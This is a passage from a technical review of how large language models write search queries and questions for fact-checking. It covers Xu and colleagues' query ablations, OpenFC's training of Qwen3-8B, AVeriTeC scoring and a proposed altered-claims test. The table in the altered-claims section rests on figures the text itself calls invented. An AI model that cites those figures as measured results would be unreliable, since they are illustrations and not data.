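To pass, claims had to follow from the question and answer, cover all the checkable content in both, and make sense on their own. Queries had to be relevant, concise and usable in Google. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-14B to reproduce 1,800 of the examples that passed.

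For the claim that Johann Strauss II was Mozart's father, "Who is Johann Strauss II's father?" failed the relevance test and "Who is Mozart's father?" passed. The second is a good open question, but the three criteria don't require open wording. The yes-or-no question "Was Johann Strauss II Mozart's father?" is also relevant, concise and usable. The filters were lenient too, and each passed more than 90% of the queries.

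Xu and colleagues isolated the effect of the queries in one experiment. They kept the trained model's claims, search engine and verifier, but used the claims as search queries in place of the queries the model had written. The F1 score for detecting hallucinated sentences fell by 4.8 points, and accuracy on sentences for which the system reached a verdict fell from 78.9% to 76.6%. This is better evidence for separate queries than RARR's combined score, because human annotators had labelled the sentences.

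The result doesn't show that the queries were neutral, though, and the verifier's rules make it harder to interpret. The verifier labels a claim a hallucination if a page is relevant but doesn't support it. A page that mentions Curie's 1911 prize without naming the field would therefore count against a true claim that it was in Chemistry. Some queries may have scored better because they found more such pages for false claims. The verifier agreed with human annotators on 91.4% of 93 claims, but the annotators followed the same rules, so their agreement doesn't test whether the rules are right.

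Other changes gave less clear results. Filtering the queries raised F1 by 3.1 points when the researchers had also filtered the claims, but by only 0.6 points when they hadn't. Replacing the trained model with separate prompts for claims and queries lowered F1 by 3.2 points, but this simultaneously changed the claims, the queries and the model that wrote them.

### OpenFC: learning to search the web

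In *OpenFC*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to decide when to search, which pages to read and when to stop. The system hides fact-checking sites and pages published after the claim, so the model can't look up a published verdict.

The training has two stages. In the first, a 30-billion-parameter search model investigates claims, and GPT-5.1 reviews every step except the first before it takes effect. GPT-5.1 isn't given the correct verdict. It is instructed to check that queries are specific to the claim, don't overlap and are likely to settle something important. The researchers kept 4,361 investigations that ended in the correct verdict after more than three tool calls (searches or page visits), and trained Qwen3-8B to imitate them.

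The second stage uses reinforcement learning on 7,483 claims that the model had got wrong at least once in three attempts. A correct verdict earns 1 point, efficient searching up to 0.15 and correct formatting 0.05. Only attempts with more than three tool calls are eligible for the efficiency bonus, which shrinks as an attempt gets longer than the shortest eligible correct one. No part of the reward depends on a query's wording.

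Average accuracy over six sets of claims rose from 57.7% after the first stage to 70.4% after the second. The average gain was 17.5 points on the three sets that also supplied training claims and 7.9 points on the other three. The model may have learned labelling patterns specific to the first three sets as well as better ways to search.

The ablations, which remove or change one part at a time, don't separate these explanations. GPT-5.1's reviews raised accuracy by 0.4 to 5.9 points on four sets, but they changed the reasoning, the queries and the decision to stop all at once. On QuanTemp++, a set of numerical claims, basic reinforcement learning reached 73.6%. Giving extra weight to the less common verdicts raised this to 86.3%, and adding the efficiency bonus instead raised it to 85.7%, though neither change rewards better-worded queries.

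Wang and colleagues also measured the queries. Between the two stages, exact repeats fell from 8.3% to 0.2% of queries, and "information gain", which measures how much each batch of results differs from earlier ones, rose from 13.7% to 14.7%. But the search model used in the first stage had a higher information gain (15.6%) and a much lower accuracy on the same claims (56.4%, compared with OpenFC's 86.9%). High information gain doesn't mean the results are relevant, since asking about Curie's birthplace, then her husband, then her university would produce plenty of new text but nothing about the 1911 prize.

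The researchers could have isolated the queries' effect on accuracy by running the trained model with the claim as its only query, or by giving it search results for an unrelated claim. If accuracy had barely changed, that effect must have been small.

### Comparing questions with references, ratings and evidence

Schlichtkrull and colleagues score systems on AVeriTeC by comparing their questions with the annotators' questions. They pair the questions to make the total similarity as high as possible, then divide that total by the number of annotators' questions. METEOR, the similarity measure, counts matching words, including synonyms and different forms of a word. The method takes little effort to run, is repeatable, and can reveal that a system never asked about part of a claim. But it can penalise a good question that no annotator thought of and miss a crucial difference in wording, such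 as the word "all" in the ClaimDecomp question about students in Georgia.

Human raters can recognise a good question even when its wording is unfamiliar. However, asking them whether a question is relevant is a mistake, since relevant questions can be useless as tests. People also tend to overrate questions that suit their hypothesis, as Swann and Giuliano's students did. It would be better to have raters write down the answer they would expect if the claim were true and the answer they would expect if it were false, and to fail the question if the two are the same.

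Evidence recall is the share of the known evidence that the queries retrieve. It is the most direct of these measures for search, and it doesn't depend on whether a model later misreads the passages. But it needs annotated evidence, and it doesn't count a different page that would settle the claim equally well. It also doesn't penalize a query that retrieves the right page along with five that repeat the error.

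### The altered-claims test

A tester can check whether questions help detect false claims by altering true ones. The tester takes 100 true claims and makes a false copy of each by changing one value, such as "Chemistry" to "Physics" in a sentence about Curie's 1911 prize. One model writes the same kind of question about both versions, a second model answers it without seeing either version, and a comparison step flags any claim that conflicts with the answer.

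The first two columns of figures below are based on invented results. The last two show how often the resulting verdicts would be right if half or a tenth of the claims in a draft were false.

| Kind of question | False copies flagged, out of 100 | True claims flagged, out of 100 | Accuracy if half are false | Accuracy if a tenth are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed, stating the value | 52 | 5 | 73.5% | 90.7% |
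| Open, leaving out the altered value | 87 | 12 | 87.5% | 87.9% |
| Open, asking about another value | 12 | 12 | 50.0% | 80.4% |
| No question, every claim accepted | 0 | 0 | 50.0% | 90.0% |

The open question about the altered value catches 35 more errors than the closed one but also raises 7 more false alarms. The difference in false alarms could be due to chance, since there were only 100 true claims. The question about another value flags true and false claims equally often, so it doesn't help tell them apart.

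Looking at the pairs shows why a question fails. If it leaves out the altered value, its wording can be identical for both copies, as with "In which field did Marie Curie win the 1911 Nobel Prize?" Suppose the 100 pairs divide like this:

- In 78 pairs, only the false copy is flagged. The answer was right.
- In nine, both are flagged. The answer was wrong and matched neither copy.
- In three, only the true claim is flagged. The answerer made the same mistake as the false copy.
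- In ten, neither is flagged. The answer was missing or too vague to conflict with either.

The tester can also supply the correct answers by hand. If a correct answer doesn't distinguish the two copies, the question is at fault. A closed question will pass this version of the test, so the tester still needs the version with a real answerer to measure any tendency to say yes.

The altered values should resemble real mistakes. Changing "Chemistry" to "Gardening" makes the test too easy, while changing a drug dose to a similar one is more realistic. Someone also has to confirm that each altered copy is false, and the model writing the questions mustn't know which value has changed.

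Even a careful test will probably be easier than checking real drafts. Jin and colleagues found that models are more likely to accept their own errors than other models' errors. Also, no web pages repeat an invented error. The tester should therefore add some errors from real drafts.

### Why final accuracy can mislead

If a tenth of the claims are false, a system that accepts everything is right 90% of the time. In the invented results, that accuracy is higher than the open question's and almost as high as the closed one's. A developer who went by accuracy would choose the closed question, or no question at all, even though the open one catches far more errors. Using equal numbers of true and false claims avoids this particular problem.

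Verdict accuracy doesn't show whether the verdicts depended on the questions. In Wang and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4 was right on 79.3% of the scientific claims both with and without web search, so its accuracy on that set is almost no evidence of the quality of its queries. On AVeriTeC, search raised its accuracy from 53.4% to 77.0%. This shows that searching helped, but not that the model's queries worked better than searching for the claim itself.

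A correct verdict can also rest on incomplete evidence. On one of He and colleagues' test sets, GPT-4o gave the right verdict for 65.0% of claims, but only 40.7% had both the right verdict and retrieved evidence that met their standard. Conversely, a model can misjudge the evidence even when a good query has found everything needed. A fair comparison of two kinds of question should therefore keep the claims, answerer, search engine and judge the same, and change only the questions.
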